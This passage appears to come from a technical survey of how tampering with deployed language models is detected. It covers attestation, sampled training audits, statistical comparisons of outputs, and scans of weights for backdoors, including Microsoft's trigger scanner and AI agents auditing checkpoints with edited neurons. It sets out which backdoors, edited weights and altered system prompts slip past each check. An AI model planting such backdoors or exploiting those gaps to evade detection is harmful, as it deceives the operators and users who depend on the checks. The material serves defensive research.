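An AI service also needs this protection on its graphics cards. On NVIDIA's recent hardware, the customer checks separate reports from the main processor and the graphics card, and the machine encrypts the data that passes between the two devices (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

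The measurement identifies the serving program, which is usually separate from the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to include them, in which the serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the report. Customers can trust that hash if they have inspected the program's source code and confirmed that it computes the hash correctly. In the four-file example, the program could hash the tokenizer, template and configuration the same way, but the report covers only what the program's author chose to include.

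*The Proxy Knows Too Much* stresses that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is benign. The expected measurement is meaningful only if someone has reviewed the source and others can rebuild the same program from it. An official release of vLLM with one of the cache faults that GRIEF found would still produce the expected measurement. A server with an altered system prompt would too, if it loads the prompt from a database after launch.

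Remote attestation helps only partly with changes in memory. The hardware keeps the host's administrators and operating system out of the protected region, so an intruder on the host can't simply rewrite the weights there. But a poisoned dependency inside the serving program is already in that region and can rewrite them. Since the hardware takes the measurement at launch, a new attestation report would look the same after the weights changed.

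The hardware can also be attacked. *πCreds* (2026) cites research in which attackers forged reports on AMD's system, gave a malicious host access to protected memory on Intel's, and extracted a signing key with a device attached to the memory. An attacker with such a key can sign any report. Chip makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that customers must trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. This is a problem when the provider is the party the customer wants to check.

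Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the encrypted link slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by under 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing. Availability is more of a problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that this kind of attestation depends on particular graphics cards and does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Zhou and colleagues also found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation.

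### Auditing training and answers after the fact

Large training jobs are difficult to run entirely inside protected hardware because they need more memory than one protected region offers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the provider work at normal speed on ordinary hardware and checking samples of the work later. The paper's system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune and run a model whose weights they are not allowed to see.

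AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer as commitments, so the provider can't change the numbers later without causing a mismatch. After training, the customer picks blocks at random. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side recomputes them and reports whether the results agree, without revealing the weights.

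The provider computes the hashes, so the hashes need an independent starting point. The customer hashes its own training data, and the provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs any contract. Each block's output is the next block's input, which links every block back to those two hashes.

If the provider tampers with $k$ blocks and the customer checks a fraction $q$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

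$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

Poisoning usually affects many blocks. Jin and colleagues consider an earlier attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. Checking a random 10% of all such blocks would give a chance of $1-0.9^{22}$, or about 90%, of checking at least one affected block.

A small edit is much easier to hide. If the provider alters the weights in a single block, then $k=1$ and the chance of detection is $q$, so a customer who checks half the blocks has a 50% chance of catching the edit. An edit to seven neurons in one layer would fit in one block. If the customer doesn't check that block, the altered weights become the accepted starting point for later blocks, which then pass their checks.

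Checking every block would close this gap but take much longer than the training itself. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, training on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds and produced 128 blocks, each of which took about 48 seconds to verify. A full check would take around 100 minutes on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

The routine overhead is more modest:

| Cost | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
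|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 11% to 28% | 18% to 36% |
| Saved data for 2,048 training examples | 179 to 304 GB | 131 to 201 GB |
| Extra time per answer | 7% to 15% | 4% to 14% |
| Time to verify one block of an answer | 18 to 27 seconds | 6 to 13 seconds |

The audit has to allow for rounding differences between machines. When it checked fine-tuning, this margin was far too small to hide a working backdoor. But Jin and colleagues found that when an audit checks answers, the usual 16-bit arithmetic leaves a margin wide enough to hide a small malicious change to the model's internal state. They call for at least 32-bit arithmetic, which doubles the memory the weights need. They add that a provider would rarely have time to compute such a change before the customer expects an answer.

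AFTUNE checks that the provider did the agreed calculation, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model or poison in the customer's own data. Jin and colleagues do not discuss system prompts or chat templates. An audit could confirm that the model processed a token sequence correctly, but a customer who doesn't know what the provider added to the prompt can't tell whether it was the right sequence.

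Cryptographic proofs would let a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights or relying on trusted hardware. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient complete system takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary engine takes to process the prompt. Such systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. A real engine's answers sometimes differ from that version's, and in those cases even an honest provider can't produce a proof.

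### Who uses these checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to offer signing. Google's model hub, Kaggle, built a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. IBM signs its Granite models but still labels signing experimental.

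The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, developers sign finished files. At the second, linked signatures connect a model to the models and data behind it. At the third, automated rules act on detailed attestations. The NVIDIA, Kaggle and IBM schemes mostly belong to the first level, so they would not show where in a model's history a problem began.

Software packages are further along in adopting provenance. According to Nesbitt, npm introduced it in April 2023 and has generated it by default for trusted publishing since July 2025, and PyPI made its attestations generally available in November 2024. Nesbitt also cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that identified complexity and unclear communication as the main obstacles to using it. Fogel and colleagues found that the templates inside repackaged models still largely lack any guarantee of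 origin.

Attestation of model servers is at an earlier stage. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a proposed standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, under which a customer's machine can unlock a developer's weights only after proving that it runs an approved serving program. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

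### Which check detects which compromise

The matrix below assumes that each check is set up well. The operator pinned the hashes of all model files and packages before the attack, verifies signatures from the expected signer at every load, and checks the branch listed in provenance records. The attested server reports a hash of its weights, and the audit samples some blocks of training and answers. Component lists have no column because they record claims without testing them.

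| Compromise | Pinned hash | Signature | Provenance attestation | Remote attestation | Sampled audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights edited or swapped after release | Detects: the bytes differ | Detects: the manifest no longer matches | Detects: the record names the original's hash | Detects: the reported hash is wrong | Partly: only if the sample includes an affected block |
| Template, tokenizer or configuration altered after release | Detects: the bytes differ | Detects: the manifest lists these files | Partly: only if the record covers these files | Partly: only if the server hashes them too | Misses: it checks the calculation, not how the prompt was assembled |
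| System prompt changed in a live database | Misses: the prompt is not a model file | Misses: the developer never signed the prompt | Misses: nobody built a new file | Misses: the prompt arrives after launch | Misses: the model processes the altered prompt correctly |
| Malicious package released through the project's own pipeline | Partly: works until the operator accepts the update | Misses: the pipeline signs the release | Partly: the branch may look wrong | Partly: the measurement changes, but so it does with any update | Partly: catches altered calculations, not stolen secrets |
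| Weights changed in memory after loading | Misses: the file on disk is intact | Misses: the check ended before the change | Misses: it describes how the file was made | Partly: keeps the host out, but not code inside the server | Partly: recomputation disagrees if the sample includes an affected block |
| Poisoned data or tampering before signing | Misses: the reference is already bad | Misses: the developer signs the bad version | Partly: may name the data for a later investigation | Misses: the server reports the expected weights | Partly: catches data the provider swapped, not poison in the customer's own |
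| Backdoor added by someone who quantizes the model | Misses: the new file has no original hash | Misses: the quantizer signs its own file | Partly: a complete record allows a repeat conversion | Misses: the server correctly reports the bad copy | Misses: the audit starts from the bad copy |
| Fake model posing as a well-known one | Partly: only if the user has the real model's hash | Detects: the real developer's signature is missing | Partly: names the true source, if someone reads it | Misses: the fake attacks the user's own machine | Misses: the harm comes before any audit |

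## Can a change be detected from a model's outputs?

None of the checks in the previous section can detect a system prompt changed in a live database. But the new prompt changes the model's answers, and anyone who receives them can examine them. Grok's users noticed several altered prompts this way in 2025. Subtler changes are much harder to notice, even for the company that runs the model.

### Three bugs that took weeks to find

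In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in its serving stack, none caused by an attack. The details below come mainly from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident record.

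| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers | Odd characters and broken code in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | The engine picked worse tokens than it should have | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

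The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. That share rose sharply from August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the error began.

Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults, and engineers found them after many user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the faults differed in symptoms, frequency and affected platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

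Average scores are also a poor way to find a fault that affects few requests. If a fraction $f$ of requests is affected and accuracy on those requests falls by $d$, the overall score falls by only

$$f \times d.$$

On a 1,000-question test where a model normally scores 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points in a typical run. If 0.8% of requests were affected ($f = 0.8\%$), the score would fall by 0.64 points even if every affected answer were wrong. At the 16% peak, a five-point loss on the affected requests would lower the score by 0.8 points, so neither drop would stand out from chance variation.

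Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, continuous monitoring, and tools for investigating user feedback while protecting users' privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to be relying on evaluations instead of unit tests, which check one component against a known correct result. His objection is sound, because a direct test of the step that picks tokens could expose a fault that barely changes an average score.

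A comparable case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the company's coding products:

- On March 4, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium. Anthropic reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions began clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
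- On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages and, together with other prompt changes, made its code worse. Anthropic removed it four days later.

The March 26 bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. The length limit also passed weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed prompt lines one at a time.

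Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality now roll out more gradually, and more of Anthropic's staff will use the same version as the public. Using the public version matters because the API was unaffected throughout, so anyone testing the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

In both years the engineers were looking for accidents, which nobody had tried to hide. An attacker could choose a change that produces fewer complaints.

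### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider can look for a change by comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Because models generate tokens partly at random, two unmodified copies will usually answer the same question differently. The outsider therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and to the service, collecting several answers to each. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two reference answers to one prompt, $z$ and $z'$ two answers from the service, and $k$ the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test estimates

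$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

and averages it over the prompts. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from each matches at only nine. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the two distributions are the same, $D$ is zero apart from sampling error.

The tester can check whether the measured distance could be due to chance by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random many times, and counting how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. The simulations allowed a 5% false alarm rate.

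A test's power is the probability that it flags a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power was 77.4% for detecting quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When one of 13 models was swapped for another, it caught the swap every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

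The test could also detect light fine-tuning. After 42 training steps on 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning evidently changes a model's outputs on unrelated text too. Edits such as Lazarus are designed to avoid this, so the result probably does not apply to them.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one provider) from nine companies, all offering Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

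None of this is evidence of tampering. Providers quantize models and change settings to save money, and only two of the nine had disclosed any step that would alter the answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent evaluations of Kimi K2 in which some providers' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. With this much variation, an attacker's change could easily be mistaken for one the provider made.

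### Allowing for honest differences

A test that flags every honest provider is useless, but a test that tolerates all honest variation may miss real changes. Mixing makes the problem worse. If a provider sends a fraction $\rho$ of requests to a different model, the distance defined above becomes

$$D(\rho) = \rho^2\, D(1),$$

because $D$ is a squared difference between averages. Diverting 10% of requests produces only 1% of the distance that a full swap would. A fault like Anthropic's routing error, at 0.8%, would produce less than a ten-thousandth.

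In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted several tests to accept a range of legitimate settings, such as different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. After this adjustment, Model Equality Testing with 200 requests had zero power to detect a provider that diverted 10% of them.

Their own method scores each answer separately. It runs the promised model over the returned text and computes

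$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ measures how surprising the model finds token $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise it would expect on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. The method first finds the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall, which absorbs most honest differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still have a $z$ above 3. For long answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, more than five in a batch of 200 raised an alarm.

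The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The table shows how often the method caught a provider that diverted 10% of 200 requests.

| Promised model | Model actually used for 10% of requests | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
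| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The closer the substitute is to the promised model, the harder it is to detect. A tampered copy of the promised model would usually be closer than any substitute in the table.

Changed prompts are sometimes easier to catch. Audits flagged one Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones. They flagged a Gemma endpoint that also adds a prompt, and uses 4-bit weights, only 0.4% of the time with short answers and 53% with long ones. An auditor can't tell from a flag alone whether the prompt, the weights or the settings are responsible.

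These methods need a copy of the promised weights, so they don't work for closed models such as Claude. Zhou and colleagues note that customers can only compare a closed model with its own earlier answers, which reveals a change over time but cannot show that the earlier answers came from the right model. A customer who buys access through a reseller can do better by comparing the reseller with the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 test substitutions across 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But an edited copy of a model probably knows almost the same things as the original, so this type of test is better suited to detecting fraud than tampering.

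### Recomputing answers token by token

A verifier who knows which random numbers the engine used can check much more precisely. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to the score $\ell_i$ of every token $i$ and taking the largest total,

$$\ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Given the seed, the prompt and the weights, a verifier can work out which token the engine should have picked.

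Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. The verifier feeds the whole conversation, including the answer, through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. At each position it compares the token $t^*$ in the answer with the best token according to its own calculation:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

If the tokens agree, $\delta$ is zero. Rounding could explain a small gap but not a large one, as in GRIEF's replays of suspicious requests.

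More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The rest differed because of the harmless rounding differences described earlier, which can have large effects. In one experiment that the paper cites, a large Qwen model given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off produced 80 different answers.

To allow for this noise, the verifier collects $\delta$ values from machines known to be running the model as specified and raises an alarm only when a batch of tokens has worse values than these. With this method, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly. Storing the key-value cache less precisely is a smaller change, and detecting it usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

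A wider margin makes changes harder to detect. For one Qwen model, the method had difficulty detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest machines included two types of NVIDIA chip, but it needed only a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same chip and software as the provider. Running the same model with a different program caused deviations about as large as those from the less precise cache. The statistics can't determine whether differences of that size are acceptable, so someone has to decide.

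Few customers can use the full method today, because the provider has to share its seeds and its procedure for picking tokens. At temperature zero, token selection isn't random, so anyone with the weights can check the outputs. However, a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests. Without seeds, the verifier can measure how unlikely the tokens are on average, but a provider can adjust the temperature of a degraded model until that average looks normal.

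Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal state. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. These records show that the model processed a text, not that it generated it, so a compromised server could insert a malicious link, run the right model over the altered answer, and produce a record that passes the check. Token-DiFR would detect the link, because the model would not have generated those tokens.

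### The arithmetic of rare triggers

The comparisons so far look for changes that affect a fair share of answers. A backdoor may affect almost none. If the trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of test inputs, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it |
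|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | about 3 million |

The last column is roughly $3/p$. Conversely, $n$ tests without a bad result show with 95% confidence only that bad results occur in fewer than about $3/n$ of such inputs. The 328 clean code fixes in Mada's experiment therefore did not rule out a rate of 0.9%.

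These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model always acts when it sees the trigger and that the tester recognizes the result. The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned acted in roughly 8% of attempts, which would multiply the number of tests needed by about 12. A tester may also not notice that a fluent answer is false.

More seriously, $p$ may be exactly zero. JFrog's secret-stealing model acts only when it has a shell, so questions in an ordinary chat window would never trigger it. An attacker who knows roughly how developers test can choose a trigger that their tests don't include.

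Comparing distributions of answers doesn't solve this problem. With one of the altered chat templates described earlier, the model's probabilities are identical to the original's whenever the trigger is absent. $D$ is then zero, and collecting more answers cannot raise the chance of detection above the false alarm rate.

If a backdoor is being used, its trigger appears in live traffic. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and one in a million contains the trigger. An operator who recomputes a random 1% of the answers with a clean copy of the model has about a 10% chance of including one of the day's ten triggered answers, and about a 95% chance over a month. In that month, the backdoor could have acted about 300 times. A test set of the same size would work as well only if it contained the trigger equally often, which its writers cannot ensure.

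The intended victims may be better able than the provider to detect a change. If a trigger is specific to one company's computers, it may appear in a large share of that company's requests. A company that has the weights could then find the change by rechecking a few hundred of its own logged answers, while the provider would need months.

Karvonen and colleagues tested settings, quantization and simulated bugs. They did not test backdoors, but a planted command should deviate strongly from what a clean copy of the model would output. Averaging would hide that deviation, because seven planted tokens with a $\delta$ of 10 each would raise the average over 5,000 tokens by only 0.014. In the experiments, methods that give more weight to rare, large deviations were better at finding rare bugs, and they would suit detecting planted commands too.

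### Which changes show up in the outputs

Test prompts are useful for changes that affect most users. Recomputing live traffic covers more cases, but it requires more access.

| Change | Comparing answers to test prompts | Recomputing logged live answers with a clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model swapped | Usually detects | Detects |
| Few requests sent to a similar model | Often misses | Detects if the sample includes enough affected answers |
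| System prompt changed for everyone | Often detects, if the tests use the same product as users | Detects if the verifier supplies the approved prompt |
| Broad loss of quality | Detects if the loss exceeds the noise | Usually detects if the fault is in serving |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Almost always misses | Detects if the sample includes a triggered answer |
| Answer rewritten at the gateway | Detects if the rewriting affects test answers | Detects if the log records what the user received |

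Recomputing answers on a clean copy can miss an attack that changes the model's input. If the log stores the full text that the model read, including an instruction the attacker added, the clean copy will follow that instruction too and the answers will match. To catch the change, the verifier has to rebuild the text from the approved system prompt and chat template, then recompute the answer from that. The logs also contain users' conversations, which many customers won't want stored.

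A clean copy may be hard to find. If the reference contains the same backdoor as the live model, both will give the same malicious answer and the comparison will show no difference. This would happen if someone poisoned the training data, or if the operator downloaded both copies from the same bad repository.

Backdoors that depend on hardware, such as FloatDoor and Weight2Shell, are a partial exception, because two copies with the same altered weights could still disagree if they ran on different types of chip. A verifier using the provider's type of chip gets the narrowest margin of error but would reproduce the malicious answer exactly. It therefore makes sense to recheck some answers on different hardware, despite the added noise.

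## Can examining the weights reveal a hidden behavior?

Testing a model's outputs exposes a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger. The altered weights are always in the file, so someone who examines them might find the backdoor before it activates. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the examiner has an unaltered model to compare with.

### With a clean copy

A developer who has kept a trusted copy of the same checkpoint can subtract one set of weights from the other:

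$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{clean}}.$$

Subtracting the clean copy of the weights from the suspect copy gives zero wherever nobody changed anything. After a Lazarus edit, only a few neurons have nonzero differences, so the developer learns exactly where the change is. A hash would show only that the file had changed. Neither method reveals what the change does, but the developer can restore the clean copy without knowing that.

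### With only a base model

Users more often have a fine-tuned or quantized model whose publisher names its base model. Almost every entry of $\Delta W$ is then nonzero for legitimate reasons, so the examiner has to look at how the change is distributed.

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and quantization changes the weights of each by about the same amount $d$. Any seven neurons then account for 7/12,000 of the total squared change, or 0.06%. If someone also changed seven neurons by $100d$ each, their share would be

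$$\frac{7\times 100^2}{7\times 100^2 + 11{,}993} \approx 85\%.$$

These numbers are made up, but there is reason to expect large changes, because an edited neuron has to raise one chosen token's score above that of every other token in the vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues recommend the comparison because the changes are concentrated in this way.

A backdoor learned through fine-tuning is harder to isolate, because the same training that planted it also changed everything else. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, separate the changes with a standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition. It writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

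$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T},$$

where part $i$ responds to inputs in the direction $v_i$ and pushes the output in the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest parts tend to correspond to behaviors that the model learned in fine-tuning.

The WeightWatch method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. While the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with each direction and records the range of values on ordinary text. A value outside that range raises an alarm. In nine setups with backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers the first time the trigger appeared, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary text.

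The same directions can also show what a model's developer emphasized in training. In popular models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of training on emoji use and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they could trace such findings to the data.

WeightWatch's false alarm rate should fall as it sees more text. If $n$ inputs come from the same source, the newest has a chance of $2/n$ of setting a new high or low in any one direction, so with $t$ directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about

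$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

This bound fails when new inputs differ from the ones that set the range. Boisvert and colleagues tried WeightWatch on their poisoned agents. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. For customer service, they had set the normal range mostly with general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline requests looked abnormal. For web tasks, they had used 10,000 recordings from the same test websites, and even that was not enough. The detector was useless for these agents because it flagged nearly every task, whether triggered or harmless.

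The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and publicly challenged people to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one participant's account, reports that comparing the weights with those of the base model quickly located the changes. They were confined to certain matrices in the attention mechanism, which controls how strongly each earlier token influences the next, and were largest in the first and last layers. In the matrices that the participants analyzed most closely, a single direction accounted for 60% to 83% of the change.

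Working out what the changes did took far more effort. The participants found inputs that made each model repeat itself endlessly, but they felt reasonably sure of the answer for only one of the three. An operator who had expected an unmodified copy could have rejected all three on finding any change. If the publisher describes a model as fine-tuned, finding changes doesn't prove tampering, so the operator would also have to work out what they do.

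### Searching for the trigger with nothing to compare

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft for cases where no trustworthy base model exists or the base itself is under suspicion. The scanner needs only the model's files, not prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior.

The scanner relies first on memorization. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and the backdoored models repeated the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings, and looks for recurring strings.

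Next, it tests each recurring string $c$ as a possible trigger by placing it before some ordinary questions. Leaving out some corrections, the score is

$$L(c) = \gamma\,A(c) + \delta\,H(c) + \zeta\,B(c),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ measures how much attention the model pays to $c$ while reading the question, $H$ measures how varied its possible answers are, and $B$ measures how probable its usual answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives the planted answer instead of its usual one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring strings really changes the model's behavior.

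Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

With only 13 clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). In each of the five missed models with a fixed sentence, the trigger either was not on the list of recurring strings or did not score in the top ten.

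The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because models learn triggers imprecisely. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest models a single token from it worked about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

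Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defense among several. It works best when the planted answer is always the same, has not been tried on models that process images, and cannot examine a model that is available only as an online service. The study concentrated on fixed triggers, so it provides little evidence about triggers that depend on context, such as the shell access that activates JFrog's model. For the last step, the researchers had to add a code analysis program to recognize insecure code, and a model that leaks secrets would need another test.

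*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a backdoor triggered by conversations showing an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, but with so few relevant outputs, a search for recurring strings has almost nothing to find. The Jane Street participants also tried a variant of Microsoft's search on a smaller practice model and found nothing unusual.

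### Searching for odd neurons

Microsoft's scanner is designed for backdoors that a model learned from poisoned examples, not for edits to a few neurons. Zeng and colleagues first tested whether AI agents could find such edits by inspecting the weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one complete checkpoint at a time, with no reference model and no hint about where to look, and let them work for up to two hours. The set contained 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones.

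Zeng and colleagues then studied how the agents recognized edited checkpoints and used part of what they learned to build an automatic detector. It computes five measurements on neurons in the last layer. Some detect weights of unusual size, and others detect signs that a neuron has been set up to produce a particular token. A simple statistical model combines the five into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint. The researchers fitted the model on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66.

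| Examiner | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 91.4% (32 of 35) | 9.7% (3 of 31) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% (83 of 114) | 1.0% (1 of 103) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% (64 of 114) | 1.9% (2 of 103) |

Of the two AI auditors, only Opus ever declared a checkpoint clean. Astra gave no verdict on the checkpoints it did not flag. Opus cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the edited ones, so its approval is only weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean.

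The two measurements that came from studying the AI auditors caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints on their own, but they also flagged 32% of clean ones. Adding the other three reduced the false alarm rate to 9.7% without losing any detections.

Both of the detector's rates are uncertain. Three false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints were variants of just three base models, and the researchers randomly assigned individual checkpoints to training or testing, so the detector was probably trained on close relatives of the checkpoints it was tested on. It can recognize more edits of the same kind, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that it recognizes other kinds.

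### Why most alarms would be false

Even if a detector catches 91% of edited models, almost all of its alarms could be false when edited models are rare. If a hub scans 100,000 checkpoints and 1 in 1,000 has been edited, the detector would correctly flag about 91 of them, but it could also wrongly flag far more of the 99,900 unedited checkpoints.

| | Edited | Clean | Share of alarms that are correct |
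|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints scanned | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the detector and then by Astra | 67 | 94 | 41% |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the detector's alarms would be correct, because clean checkpoints far outnumber edited ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms, and Zeng and colleagues had 31.

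Edited models may also be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. If they were as rare as the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found (about 1 in 45,000), only about 1 alarm in 4,800 would be correct.

The last row of the table shows what a second, independent check would add. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a checkpoint flagged by both has been edited are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{91.4\%}{9.7\%}\times\frac{72.8\%}{0.97\%}\approx 0.7,$$

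which corresponds to a probability of about 41%. The price is that the hub now catches 67 of the 100 edited checkpoints instead of 91. Astra also would not have to examine the whole hub, only the 9,759 checkpoints that the detector had flagged.

That calculation is probably too favorable because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two of the detector's measurements came from watching AI auditors, so a clean model odd enough to fool one check may well fool the other. Astra's false alarm rate is also based on only one mistake in 103. If the true rate were 5%, which is consistent with the data, the alarm would be correct in only about 12% of cases where both checks raise one.

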